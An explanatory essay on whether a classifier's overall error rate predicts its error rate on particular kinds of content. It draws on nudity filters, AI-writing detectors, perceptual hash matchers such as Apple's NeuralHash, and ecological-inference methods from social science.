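# Whether a classifier's overall error rate predicts its error rate on particular kinds of content

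## What an error rate measures, and on which material

A classifier is a system that sorts items into flagged and not flagged. Spam filters do this with email, AI-writing detectors with student essays, and moderation systems with uploaded pictures. A classifier can make two kinds of mistake: flagging a harmless item (a false positive) or missing a target, an item of the kind it is meant to find (a false negative). Vendors and regulators usually describe a classifier by one rate for each mistake, typically measured on a mixed corpus, a collection that pools many kinds of content. The people who read these figures mostly care about a narrower set of items, such as their own photographs or the essays of one chemistry class. Whether a rate for the whole corpus carries over to one kind of content depends partly on arithmetic and partly on fact, and a good deal on how one defines "rate" and "carries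 over".

A nudity filter that runs over personal photo libraries is one example. Apple's Sensitive Content Warning analyses photos and videos on the device and blurs those that might contain nudity. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) reported that Google was working to build its own version into the screen where Android users pick photos for an app. Two days later, the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) announced legislation to switch such filters on by default and to block nude images in every feature of a device, including the camera, unless the user proves they are an adult.

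A filter that looks for sexually explicit pictures in the photo libraries of a few hundred families would have to process landscapes, photographed documents, newborn photos, beach holidays and the occasional medical picture, such as a rash sent to a doctor. If a baby in the bath counts as harmless, then babies, swimmers and rashes are benign look-alikes, meaning harmless items that resemble the target. Landscapes and receipts should give the filter little trouble. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) argued that nobody had ever truly built a filter that reliably reports pornography and leaves out medical images, fine art and people in bathing suits. Animals can be look-alikes too. 404 Media's *Apple’s iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* describes a blurred video of a dog lying on her back with her nipples showing. This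 single case doesn't establish an error rate, which requires counting errors.

### Four counts and their denominators

Here are invented counts for 100,000 photos from those libraries.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags (495 out of 99,000, or 0.5%). The false negative rate is the share of targets that it misses (100 out of 1,000, or 10%), and recall is the share that it catches (90%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets (900 out of 1,395, or about 65%). The base rate is the share of targets in the whole collection (1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%). Each rate has a different denominator, and most of the confusion about error rates comes from swapping one for another. The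 most common swap is to conclude from a 0.5% false positive rate that 199 flags in 200 are right, when more than one in three in this table is wrong.

A single error rate that combines both kinds of mistake is worse still. Here it is 595 in 100,000, or about 0.6%. A filter that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 1%, so it could be advertised as 99% accurate.

Precision depends on the base rate, even when the filter stays the same. If only 100 of the 100,000 photos were explicit and both error rates were unchanged, the filter would catch 90 explicit photos and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones, so precision would fall from 65% to 15%.

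Both error rates depend on the threshold. Most classifiers give each item a score and flag whatever scores above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter might catch 970 explicit photos instead of 900, but wrongly flag 1,980 other photos instead of 495. The false negative rate would drop to 3% and the false positive rate would rise to 2%. A false positive rate is therefore incomplete without the false negative rate at the same threshold, since a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero.

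Official documents also confuse these measures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which reviews how online services look for child sexual abuse material, explains the threshold trade-off correctly. But it wrongly infers a false positive rate of 0.1% from the 99% precision it reports for a classifier made by the child-protection non-profit Thorn. If the classifier catches 90% of targets, both figures can hold only in a collection with about one target for every nine harmless items. Targets are far rarer in real traffic. According to the same report, Microsoft identified some 26,000 abuse items among the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024. On that volume, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag around 9.6 million items. Even if there were ten times as many targets as Microsoft found, fewer than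 three flags in a hundred would be correct.

The Commission also lists an "error ratio" for each provider, but the providers calculated their 2024 ratios in different ways. Google's 0.54% is the share of automatically flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm (10 of 1,834). Meta's 0.12% is the share of items acted on that it later restored after appeals, so a wrongly removed picture is not counted as an error if its owner never appealed. The 13% reported by Yubo, a social app, is the share of cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action. LinkedIn reported 0%, but it had no appeals and therefore no reversals. None of these figures is a false positive rate, because none of the providers divided by the number of harmless items.

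### What counts as one case

Denominators can also differ in their units. Turnitin, whose software checks student work for AI writing, publishes two "false positive rates". In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, puts them at under 1% for documents and around 4% for sentences. The document figure applies to documents with at least 20% AI writing. This must mean 20% by the detector's estimate, since a wrongly flagged document contains no AI writing. The sentence figure is the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human, which is one minus precision rather than a false positive rate, so neither figure can replace the other. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), the company changed how it discussed the two after feedback from educators. It also ran the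 detector on 800,000 academic samples from before ChatGPT, which is a sound way to measure a false positive rate because practically every flag on them is a mistake.

For a filter that scores each photo by itself, the natural unit is the image. Image matchers work differently. They reduce each picture to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to survive resizing and compression, and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known images. Every comparison is a fresh chance of error. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute, sets out the arithmetic for face recognition, where a system searches for one face among *N* enrolled people. If *p* is the chance of a false match in a single comparison, then the chance of at least one false match in the search is

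1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *p* when that product is small.

A matcher that errs once in a billion comparisons will therefore err on about one picture in a thousand when the list holds a million entries. NIST adds that a significant minority of face-search algorithms do not compare the picture with each entry separately, and that some keep the error rate per search steady as the list grows. The formula does not hold for those algorithms, so only a trial can establish their error rate per search.

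An error rate can change greatly with the unit it is counted in, as a test of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matcher, shows. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another. At the stricter of two settings, they found one pair of visibly different photos that counted as a match. They report a false positive rate of 0.001%, because two of the 202,599 images were involved. But the photos make about 20.5 billion pairs, so one could equally call the rate one in 20.5 billion. The Commission repeats an estimate for PhotoDNA of at most 1 in 50 billion, without giving a unit. Counted per image, the new result is about 500,000 times worse than that estimate. Counted per pair, it is about two and a half times worse, a difference too small to establish from a single event. The wording of the original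 design requirement, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote, favours counting per image. But the rate per image depends on the size of the collection, since each added photo brings new pairs, and they extrapolate it to 0.005% for a million photos and 0.51% for a hundred million.

A third unit is the account. In 2021 Apple proposed to match photos bound for its cloud storage against known abuse images, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. New America explained that Apple could not examine anything until an account had 30 matches. Apple's published test, by contrast, used about 100 million photos, and Open Privacy complained that outsiders knew almost nothing about the make-up of that set. Converting a rate per image into a rate per account also requires the number of photos in a library and an assumption about whether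 errors within one library are independent. Whether they are independent depends on what the photos show. If a parent has 300 pictures of one baby on one blanket, a system that misreads one of them will probably misread many. A 30-match threshold protects much less well against clustered errors like these than against scattered ones.

### Three things "predicts" can mean

The nudity filter's 99,000 harmless photos fall into five content categories, based on what they show: 50,000 landscapes, 36,000 documents, 10,000 beach scenes, 2,500 newborn photos and 500 medical pictures. The filter's 0.5% error rate is its overall rate, and the share of newborn photos that it flags is a category rate. Saying that the overall rate "predicts" the newborn rate could mean any of three things.

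If "predicts" means that the two rates are equal, or nearly so, nothing in the table of counts supports the claim. A parent who reads 0.5% on the box and expects about a dozen of 2,500 baby photos to be blurred is assuming that they are equal. But if 300 of the 495 false flags fell on newborn photos, the newborn rate would be 12%, and every figure in the table would be the same.

A weaker claim is that the overall rate sets a useful upper limit on the category rate. Some limit always exists, because a category cannot contain more false flags than the whole corpus. Its usefulness depends on the category share, which is the fraction of harmless items that belong to the category. A regulator who wants to rule out a disastrous error rate could rely on the limit without knowing the category rate itself.

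Finally, overall error rates might predict how classifiers rank on a particular kind of content. A phone maker choosing between two filters may not care what their error rates on newborn photos are, as long as the filter with the lower overall error rate also has the lower rate on those photos.

Any of these claims can hold while another fails. If every filter's error rate on newborn photos is ten times its overall rate, the two rates are far from equal, but the overall rates still rank the filters correctly on newborn photos. If two filters have overall rates of 0.50% and 0.52%, and newborn rates of 0.6% and 0.5%, each filter's two rates are near enough to equal for most purposes, but the overall rates rank the filters wrongly on newborn photos. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for another, and many arguments about whether benchmark figures "generalise" would be shorter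 if the parties said which claim they meant. The same three questions arise for false negatives, where the categories are kinds of target content instead of kinds of harmless content.

### Kinds of content and groups of people

A content category is defined by what an item shows or is, but much of the best-known evidence on uneven error rates compares groups of people, divided by sex, age, skin tone or country of birth. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false positive rates in face matching are often more than 100 times higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. It adds that the absolute differences are often under one percentage point. Whether the relative or the absolute difference matters depends on how many comparisons a system makes.

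Such findings bear on content because an overall error rate is calculated the same way whether the groups are demographic or are kinds of content, such as newborn photos and landscapes. For face search, NIST multiplies each group's error rate by the number of searches for that group, adds up the resulting false positives and divides by the total number of searches. NIST also reports that experts widely consider the false match rate for fingerprints and irises to be the same across demographic groups. For faces, the rate differs between groups. So one cannot tell without measuring whether an overall rate matches the rate for each group, even among systems that do similar jobs.

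The size of the gaps does not transfer to other kinds of content. A hundredfold spread in error rates between groups of faces cannot be used to estimate the spread between beach scenes and receipts, which might be smaller or much larger, since receipts and beaches differ far more than two faces do.

Errors on a particular subject are sometimes also errors against a particular group of users. New America predicted that Apple's 2021 message filter would disproportionately affect LGBTQ+ young people because their messages about gender and sexuality would set it off more often. It offered no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, since a filter that makes mistakes on a subject will make them against people who send pictures of that subject. Mistakes on newborn photos similarly affect new parents, and an audit that sorted users only by sex and skin tone could easily miss those mistakes.

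## What an average can and cannot say about its parts

An overall false positive rate is an average of category rates, and the test collection supplies the weights. Suppose a corpus holds *N* harmless items, each in exactly one category. A category with share *w* holds *wN* of them, and if the classifier flags a fraction *f* of those, it makes *wfN* false flags there. Adding up the false flags over all *k* categories and dividing by *N* gives the overall rate *F*:

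*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

The equation holds regardless of how the classifier works or how hard the items are. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, call its two-group version the "accounting identity". They apply it to elections, where a candidate's vote share in a precinct is the average of support among black voters and support among everyone else, weighted by group size.

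For the nudity filter, here is one invented way to spread the 495 false flags over the five categories.

| Category | Harmless photos | Share | False flags | Category rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 50,000 | 50.5% | 15 | 0.03% |
| Documents | 36,000 | 36.4% | 18 | 0.05% |
| Beach scenes | 10,000 | 10.1% | 120 | 1.2% |
| Newborn photos | 2,500 | 2.5% | 300 | 12% |
| Medical pictures | 500 | 0.5% | 42 | 8.4% |
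| All | 99,000 | 100% | 495 | 0.5% |

None of the five categories has an error rate near 0.5%. Landscapes and documents make up 87% of the harmless photos, so they largely set the average, but most of the errors occur in the other three categories.

The same equation holds for false negatives, but its weights are shares of the target items. Suppose the 1,000 explicit photos consist of 700 professional pictures, 250 phone selfies and 50 drawings, and the filter misses 20, 50 and 30 of them. The category rates are then about 3%, 20% and 60%, and the overall rate is 10%. Landscapes carry half the weight in the false positive rate and none in the false negative rate. Because the two overall rates average over different sets of photos, a tester can change one without changing the other. Adding another 99,000 landscapes would lower the filter's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.27% and leave its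 false negative rate at 10%.

### How far a category can stray from the average

Someone who knows the overall rate and a category's share, but no category rate, can still work out a range. There are *FN* false flags in total. At worst they all fall in one category, which holds *wN* items, so its rate cannot exceed *F*/*w* (or 100%, if *F*/*w* is larger than that). For the other end of the range, put as many false flags as possible outside the category. The rest of the corpus has room for (1 − *w*)*N* of them, and any left over must fall inside. Together:

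max(0, (*F* − (1 − *w*)) / *w*) ≤ *f* ≤ min(1, *F* / *w*)

The lower limit is nearly always zero. It rises above zero only when *F* is greater than 1 − *w*, and with an overall rate of 0.1% that requires a category with more than 99.9% of the harmless items. The upper limit is the useful one. For an overall rate of 0.1% it comes to this:

| Category's share of harmless items | Highest possible category rate |
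|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless photos overall, its error rate on a category that makes up 0.5% of them can be anything up to 20%, and its rate on one that makes up 0.1% can be anything at all. In a corpus of a million harmless photos, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 false flags. If 1,000 of those photos show newborns, the filter could flag every one of them and no others.

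A regulator can also use the limit to work out which categories are certain to meet a standard. If the standard is a false positive rate of at most 1% in every category, an overall rate of 0.1% guarantees this only for categories that contain at least a tenth of the harmless items. This assumes that the overall rate is exact, but in practice it is estimated from a sample and has a margin of error.

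For missed targets the limit is usually weaker, because miss rates tend to be higher. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for a classifier's error on the worst fraction of its data, and points out that 90% accuracy is compatible with 100% error on a tenth of the items. The classifier with the lower average error therefore also has the lower limit, but it could still have the higher error rate on a particular kind of content. The limit therefore does little to help a buyer decide which of two filters is better on newborn photos.

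The worst tenth in that calculation consists entirely of mistakes, whereas most real categories also contain items that the classifier handles correctly. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a less pessimistic calculation for testers who know something about each item. The tester picks some attributes, such as a patient's age and race in a model that predicts drug doses, and trains a second model to estimate the expected error for each combination of them. Averaging the highest estimates, up to a chosen share of the population, gives the worst error on any group of at least that share that the attributes can define. The tester can also start with an acceptable error and find the smallest share at which every such group stays within it. If the attributes are detailed enough to identify each item and its label, the result is the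 same as Zhai and colleagues' formula. The less pessimistic result depends on data about each item, which a published overall rate does not contain.

### Ecological inference

Social scientists have known about this problem for much longer. Voting is secret, so they can see how a precinct voted and who lives there, but not how each group voted. Inferring the behaviour of groups or individuals from such totals is called "ecological inference" because the data describe areas.

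The classic warning is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used literacy figures from the 1930 US census. Across the country's nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946. Across individual people, the correlation between being black and being illiterate was only 0.203. People born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.118), yet divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). The correlation for black residents also depended on the size of the areas, falling from 0.946 to 0.773 when Robinson used the 48 states instead of the nine divisions. Robinson explained that an area's totals, such as its numbers of black and illiterate residents, do not determine how many residents are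 both, so many different individual correlations fit the same totals.

Writers after Robinson named this mistake the ecological fallacy. It is easy to make with classifiers. Suppose an analyst compares the nudity filter's results across a few hundred families and finds more false flags in libraries with more beach photos. This doesn't show that beach photos set off the filter. Families who go to the beach a lot may also have small children, and all the false flags may be on bath photos.

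In 1953 Duncan and Davis asked only which values the totals rule out. The limits in the previous section are theirs, and are usually called the method of bounds. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces their example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Even if every nonwhite woman was a domestic servant, 6,073 white women must have been servants too. The totals therefore place the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the share of nonwhite women could be anything from 0% to 100%. Small categories in a test corpus have the same problem, because the total number of errors is often large enough that every item in the category could be an error.

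No other calculation from the same totals can give narrower limits. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits as "sharp", which means that the totals are compatible with every value between them, and adds that the range is often wide. Narrowing the range requires an assumption or more data, and usually both.

One common approach is to compare areas with different mixes, and the same can be done for a classifier by comparing corpora. Suppose a filter has an overall false positive rate of 0.2% on a corpus where 1% of the harmless photos show newborns, and 0.6% on another where 5% do. If the filter's rate on newborns is the same in both corpora, and so is its rate on everything else, the only solution is 10.1% on newborns and 0.1% on the rest. Without that assumption, each new corpus adds one equation and two unknowns, as Tam Cho and Manski point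 out for precincts. The assumption could easily fail here, since newborn photos from a maternity ward don't look much like those from a family album.

Weaker assumptions also help. Elzayn and colleagues estimated Covid vaccination rates by party from US county data. They assumed only that two effects had the same direction: the gap between Republicans and Democrats within a county, and the effect on either party's members of living among more Republicans. Their range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds. Jiang and colleagues made a different assumption and tested their method on real datasets where the answer was known. On the datasets that met their conditions, the method narrowed the range by about 45% on average, and the range still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. Both methods need figures from many areas, so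 a buyer who has one overall rate from one corpus can use neither.

### Why errors collect

The method of bounds shows only what is possible, so a 20% error rate in one category may be unlikely even though it is consistent with a 0.1% overall rate. False flags mostly fall on benign look-alikes, which tend to be of a few kinds, so some categories can have rates well above the average. If false flags fell on harmless items at random, every large enough category would have a rate close to the average, and the bounds would hardly matter.

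Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind*, distinguish two reasons a classifier may do badly on a category. The category may be inherently hard because it resembles the opposite class, or it may be rare in the training data. A model trained to minimise its average error can neglect a rare category because mistakes there barely raise the average. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, such a model's accuracy on the rare categories falls towards zero as their share of the data shrinks, while a model trained to do well on its worst category gets nearly all of them right. Developers who know the categories can correct for rarity in training, but they can't remove a resemblance, such as that between a baby in the bath and a naked person. Researchers call the resulting unevenness hidden stratification, and medical images are a well-known case.

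Harmless photos that modestly resemble what a filter is meant to catch can have a much higher error rate than ordinary harmless photos. Suppose the filter's scores for ordinary harmless photos follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter flags photos that score above a threshold of 3. It then wrongly flags 0.135% of ordinary photos. If scores for a look-alike category are also normally distributed with the same spread but have a mean of 1.5, half as far from the threshold, the filter wrongly flags 6.7% of that category, about fifty times the rate for ordinary photos.

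If look-alikes make up 1% of the harmless photos, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 6.68% ≈ 0.134% + 0.067% ≈ 0.20%

and a third of all false positives come from that 1%. If they make up 20%, the same classifier with the same threshold has an overall rate of 1.44%, about seven times higher, and look-alikes account for 93% of the errors.

Changing the threshold changes the picture in a less obvious way. With look-alikes at 1% of the harmless photos:

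| Threshold | Ordinary photos flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Overall rate | Look-alikes' part of all false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 6.7% | 0.20% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.62% | 0.009% | 66% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives for both groups, but by a much larger factor for ordinary photos. A vendor who moves the threshold from 3 to 4 can report that overall false positives have fallen to about a twentieth of their previous level, though for look-alike photos they have fallen only to about a tenth. So in this model, a very low overall rate understates the look-alike rate by a larger factor than a mediocre overall rate does.

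The bell curve is a convenience, and the far tail, where the threshold sits, is where real scores are most likely to depart from it. The fiftyfold gap is an illustration and not an estimate for any product. The general mechanism does not depend on these particular numbers, though. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) derives a formula for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. If the features are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, a group's accuracy is

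½ × (1 + erf(*d* / √2))

where *d* is the distance from the group's mean to the decision boundary in standard deviations, and erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under the bell curve. For *d* = 3 the formula gives 99.865%, and for *d* = 1.5 it gives 93.3%, which match the two false positive rates above.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a related argument about risk scores for people. When the distribution of risk differs between groups, a single threshold will typically produce different error rates for them, and those differences reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. This is a reason not to infer carelessness from a filter's uneven error rates. But a parent with 300 blurred baby photos still needs to know the error rate for that category, whatever the cause.

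### The error-share ratio

One simple way to measure how unevenly errors fall is to divide a category's share of the errors by its share of the data. In the nudity filter's table, newborn photos are 2.5% of the harmless photos and receive 61% of the false flags, a ratio of 24. A category's share of the errors is *wf*/*F*, so dividing it by *w* gives *f*/*F*, the category rate divided by the overall rate (here 12% over 0.5%). Anyone who knows the overall rate can multiply the ratio by it to get the category rate.

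Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, calls this the Disparity Ratio and applies it to two models that put Japanese verbs into the past tense. The models are not classifiers, but their overall error rates are also averages over different kinds of input. Both models were right about 97% of the time. One irregular type made up only 37 of the 3,958 verbs in the dataset (0.9%) but accounted for 16 of the first model's 53 errors and 22 of the second's 51, which gives ratios of 34 and 48. Another irregular type, with 3% of the verbs, had ratios of about 8 and 4, and the regular verbs all had ratios of 0.6 or below. Zhang takes the data shares from the whole dataset rather than the test sets, so these ratios do not convert exactly into error rates, but the errors are far too concentrated to be due to chance.

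Zhang also removed verb types to see which ones reduced accuracy. Without the 37 verbs, the second model's accuracy rose from 97.73% to 99.75%, compared with 98.95% with all 157 irregular verbs removed. Zhang takes this as evidence that the 37 verbs had disrupted the learning of the others. This evidence is weak because removing hard verbs from the test raises the average even if the model learns the others no better. The gap between the two results is also only about three errors in a single training run, on a test of some 400 verbs.

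One weakness of the ratio as a published figure is that it depends on the mix of content. In the bell-curve example, the filter flags 6.7% of look-alikes whether they make up 1% or 20% of the photos. Their ratio is 33 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, only because the larger share of look-alikes raises the average they are compared with. The ratio is useful for spotting trouble within one corpus, but the category rate is better for comparing corpora.

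### From one mix to another

Someone who has the category rates can predict the overall rate on any new collection by putting the new shares into the equation. Take a family with a new baby whose harmless photos are 40% newborns, 30% landscapes, 20% documents, 9% beach scenes and 1% medical pictures. With the category rates from the filter's table, the predicted false positive rate is

0.40 × 12% + 0.30 × 0.03% + 0.20 × 0.05% + 0.09 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 8.4% ≈ 5.0%

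Out of 1,000 harmless photos, the family should expect the filter to blur about 50, ten times as many as the rate on the box implies. This prediction assumes that the error rate in each category is about the same for the family's photos as in the test, so that their baby photos are about as hard for the filter as the test's baby photos.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves that a new mix can change the overall rate by at most the fraction of the collection that switches category, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. In the example, 38% of the photos switch category and the gap is about 12 percentage points, so the rate can move by at most 4.5 points. It moves by almost exactly that much, because nearly all the change is from the easiest kinds of photo to the hardest. The limit is useful to someone who knows roughly how much the category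 rates differ but not the details of the new collection. Knowing only the overall rate is not enough, because the gap could then be anything up to 100 points.

The five category rates can't be calculated from the overall rate, because one equation can't determine five unknowns. The overall rate on one mix therefore doesn't determine the rate on another, and it constrains the new rate less the more the mix changes. Tam Cho and Manski describe an example from American politics. In 1996 the Democratic candidate for president won 379 of the 538 electoral votes. Researchers asked how many the Democrats would have won if each age and ethnic group in each state had voted as it did in 1996 but had been the size forecast for a later year. They used only the state results and the group sizes, with no data on how each group had voted. For the population forecast for 2004, the answer was between 302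 and 477. For 2020 it was between 51 and 538, which is nearly the whole possible range.

A vendor who chooses the test corpus also chooses how much each kind of content counts towards the average. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments in which a company declares the mix of cases its system will meet, and an auditor then tests the system on that mix against a 5% failure limit. Most of the systems had a true failure rate above 5%. These systems passed 0.2% of the time when the companies declared the true mix, and 46% of the time when the companies could freely shift the declared mix towards easy cases. A company can do this without falsifying any test results, though the simulation doesn't measure how often real companies do.

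Even when an audit samples content in the same proportions as real traffic, the overall error rate can be low while the rate in one category is high. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails on 15% of the cases in a subgroup and on 2% of all others. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 cases against the 5% limit passes the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always passes it. The larger audit passes the system more often because it measures the overall rate more precisely, and that rate is below 5%.

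deVadoss concludes that an overall audit is no evidence at all about the subgroup. For a subgroup this small, that is right: *F*/*w* comes to 213%, which excludes nothing. For larger ones it goes too far. When the subgroup makes up a tenth of the traffic in the same simulation, the overall rate is 3.3%, and a subgroup rate above 33% is impossible. That is a weak limit, though someone worried about total failure would be glad to have it.

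### When the average is a good guide

If a category makes up nearly the whole corpus, its error rate must be close to the average. If its share is 95% and the overall rate is 0.1%, its error rate cannot exceed about 0.105%. An overall rate from a corpus of family photos is therefore a good guide to family photos in general, even if it is a poor guide to the bath pictures among them.

The overall rate also predicts each category's rate when the categories are equally difficult. If every category has the same rate *f*, the equation gives *F* = *f* whatever the weights are, so the overall rate also holds for every new mix. Sohoni and colleagues observe that two categories must have the same rate if they have the same distribution in a model's internal features, since the model's output depends only on those features. For a filter that uses one threshold, the rates are equal if the same fraction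 of each category scores above it. Categories that look very different to a person can meet this condition, as landscapes and receipts probably do for a nudity filter.

A developer can also make the false positive rates equal by setting a separate threshold for each category. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 4.5 for look-alikes would bring their false positive rate down to 0.135%, the same as for ordinary photos. But the false negative rates would then differ between categories. If explicit photos score 5 on average, with the same spread, a threshold of 3 misses 2.3% of them and a threshold of 4.5 misses 31%. The system must recognise the category before it applies the threshold, so it would also apply the higher threshold to an explicit photo that it mistook for a bath picture.

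Zhai and colleagues describe a different remedy, which uses randomness to spread out the errors. Suppose a system has five models, each 90% accurate, and picks one at random for every item. If at least four of the five are right on each item, no item has more than a 20% chance of an error, so no category, however small, has an expected error rate above 20%. The average accuracy is still 90%. A single model with that average could get every item wrong in a category that makes up a tenth of the data. The 20% limit depends on how the five models' errors overlap, which someone has to check item by item.

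In the last three cases, the overall rate does not show whether the condition holds. A tester has to measure the category rates, or something equally detailed, before using the average in their place.

### Precision within a category

Equal error rates do not make flags equally trustworthy, because the base rate varies from one kind of content to another. To see this, one needs categories that contain both targets and harmless items, such as the place where a photo was taken. In a category with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

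precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the filter catches 90% of explicit photos and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, in both bathrooms and offices. Among 10,000 bathroom photos, 2,000 are explicit. The filter flags 1,800 of those and 40 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 office photos, only 20 are explicit. The filter flags 18 of those and 50 harmless ones, so about 26% of its flags are right. A moderator could act on the bathroom flags with little checking, but would have to check every office flag.

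The pooled precision for all 20,000 photos is 95%, which is close to the bathroom figure and far from the office figure. Precision is also a weighted average, but its weights are shares of the flagged items, and 1,840 of the 1,908 flags come from bathrooms. These weights depend partly on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged ten times as many office photos, its precision in offices would be lower, and offices would also count for more in its overall precision.

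## One image matcher tested on different kinds of picture

Several people have tested Apple's image matcher, NeuralHash, on different kinds of picture, so both an overall error rate and some category rates are public. NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce a photo to a 96-bit perceptual hash. Apple built it for a 2021 plan to check photos bound for its cloud storage against a list of known abuse images. The company withdrew the plan after strong criticism, but the software remains on its devices. Apple insisted that NeuralHash was not a content classifier, because the company had not trained it on abuse images and it only checks whether one picture is a version of another, so one might expect it to make mistakes equally often on every kind of photo.

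### Apple's own test

Apple (2021) matched 100 million harmless photographs against hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that gathers reports of child sexual abuse material. Human review confirmed 3 false positives, a rate of 0.03 per million photos. With only three errors, the true rate for that mix of photos could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.09 per million, which is still very low.

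Apple also tested about 500,000 adult pornographic images and found no false positives. Testing this category separately made sense because lawful pornography can look similar to abuse images. Apple gave no result for any other category.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher, complained that outsiders did not know the mix of photos in Apple's test. In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, she added that a hash intended for images in general may not treat all images alike. She also thought the test was small. WhatsApp users uploaded 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017, and at Apple's measured rate that many photos would produce about 135 false matches a day. She also objected that the error rate depends on the length of the list, which Apple had not published.

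Apple's test on adult images found no errors in 500,000 images, which shows only that the error rate is below about 6 per million, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 200 times the rate Apple measured on its general photographs. If the true rate on adult images were 1 per million, more than thirty times the overall rate, a test of this size would still have about a 61% chance of finding no errors.

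For categories that Apple did not separate out, the results give only an upper limit on the error rate, which depends on the category's share of the photos. If 100,000 of the 100 million photographs showed newborns, all three errors could have been among those, a rate of 30 per million.

Apple tested its matcher against NCMEC's collection, but it planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. A shorter list gives each photo fewer chances of a false match, so the false-match rate in use might have been lower than in the test.

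### From one photo to one account

Apple promised less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. To set a threshold that would keep this promise, it assumed an error rate of 1 per million photos instead of the 0.03 per million it had measured. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 33. It also assumed that every library was larger than any customer's actual library, and arrived at a threshold of 30 matches.

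If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm depends on a single number, *m*, the expected number of false matches in the library. This is the number of photos multiplied by the error rate per photo. The chance of reaching 30 is then, to a very good approximation,

P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!, summed over *k* = 0 to 29

| Expected false matches (*m*) | Chance of 30 or more |
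|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| 5.8 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 4 million |
| 20 | 1 in 46 |
| 30 | about 1 in 2 |

At Apple's assumed error rate, a library of a million photos has an *m* of 1, and the chance of a false alarm is negligible. If the error rate on that owner's kind of photo were 10 per million, the chance would be 1 in 4 million. The tenfold increase in the error rate would make a false alarm more than 10²⁶ times as likely, and its chance would be 250,000 times the limit Apple promised.

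Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* called Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental errors, and noted that the library size Apple had assumed could be worked out from the threshold. If 30 is the smallest threshold that meets the target, that size is about 5.5 million photos, which is more than almost anyone has. For someone with 20,000 photos, the error rate would have to reach about 290 per million before the chance of a false alarm exceeded one in a trillion.

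Even a library of a million adult images, at the highest rate consistent with Apple's test, would have an *m* of 6 and a false-alarm chance of about 2.6 in a trillion. The limited evidence on adult images therefore does little to weaken the promise, as long as errors are independent.

False matches may well not be independent of one another. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions on a software blog, quotes Lewis on burst shots, the rapid series of photos a phone takes of one scene. She noted that Apple's system removed duplicates, but the photos in a burst are different photos of the same subject, so one false match could become several unless Apple had guarded against this.

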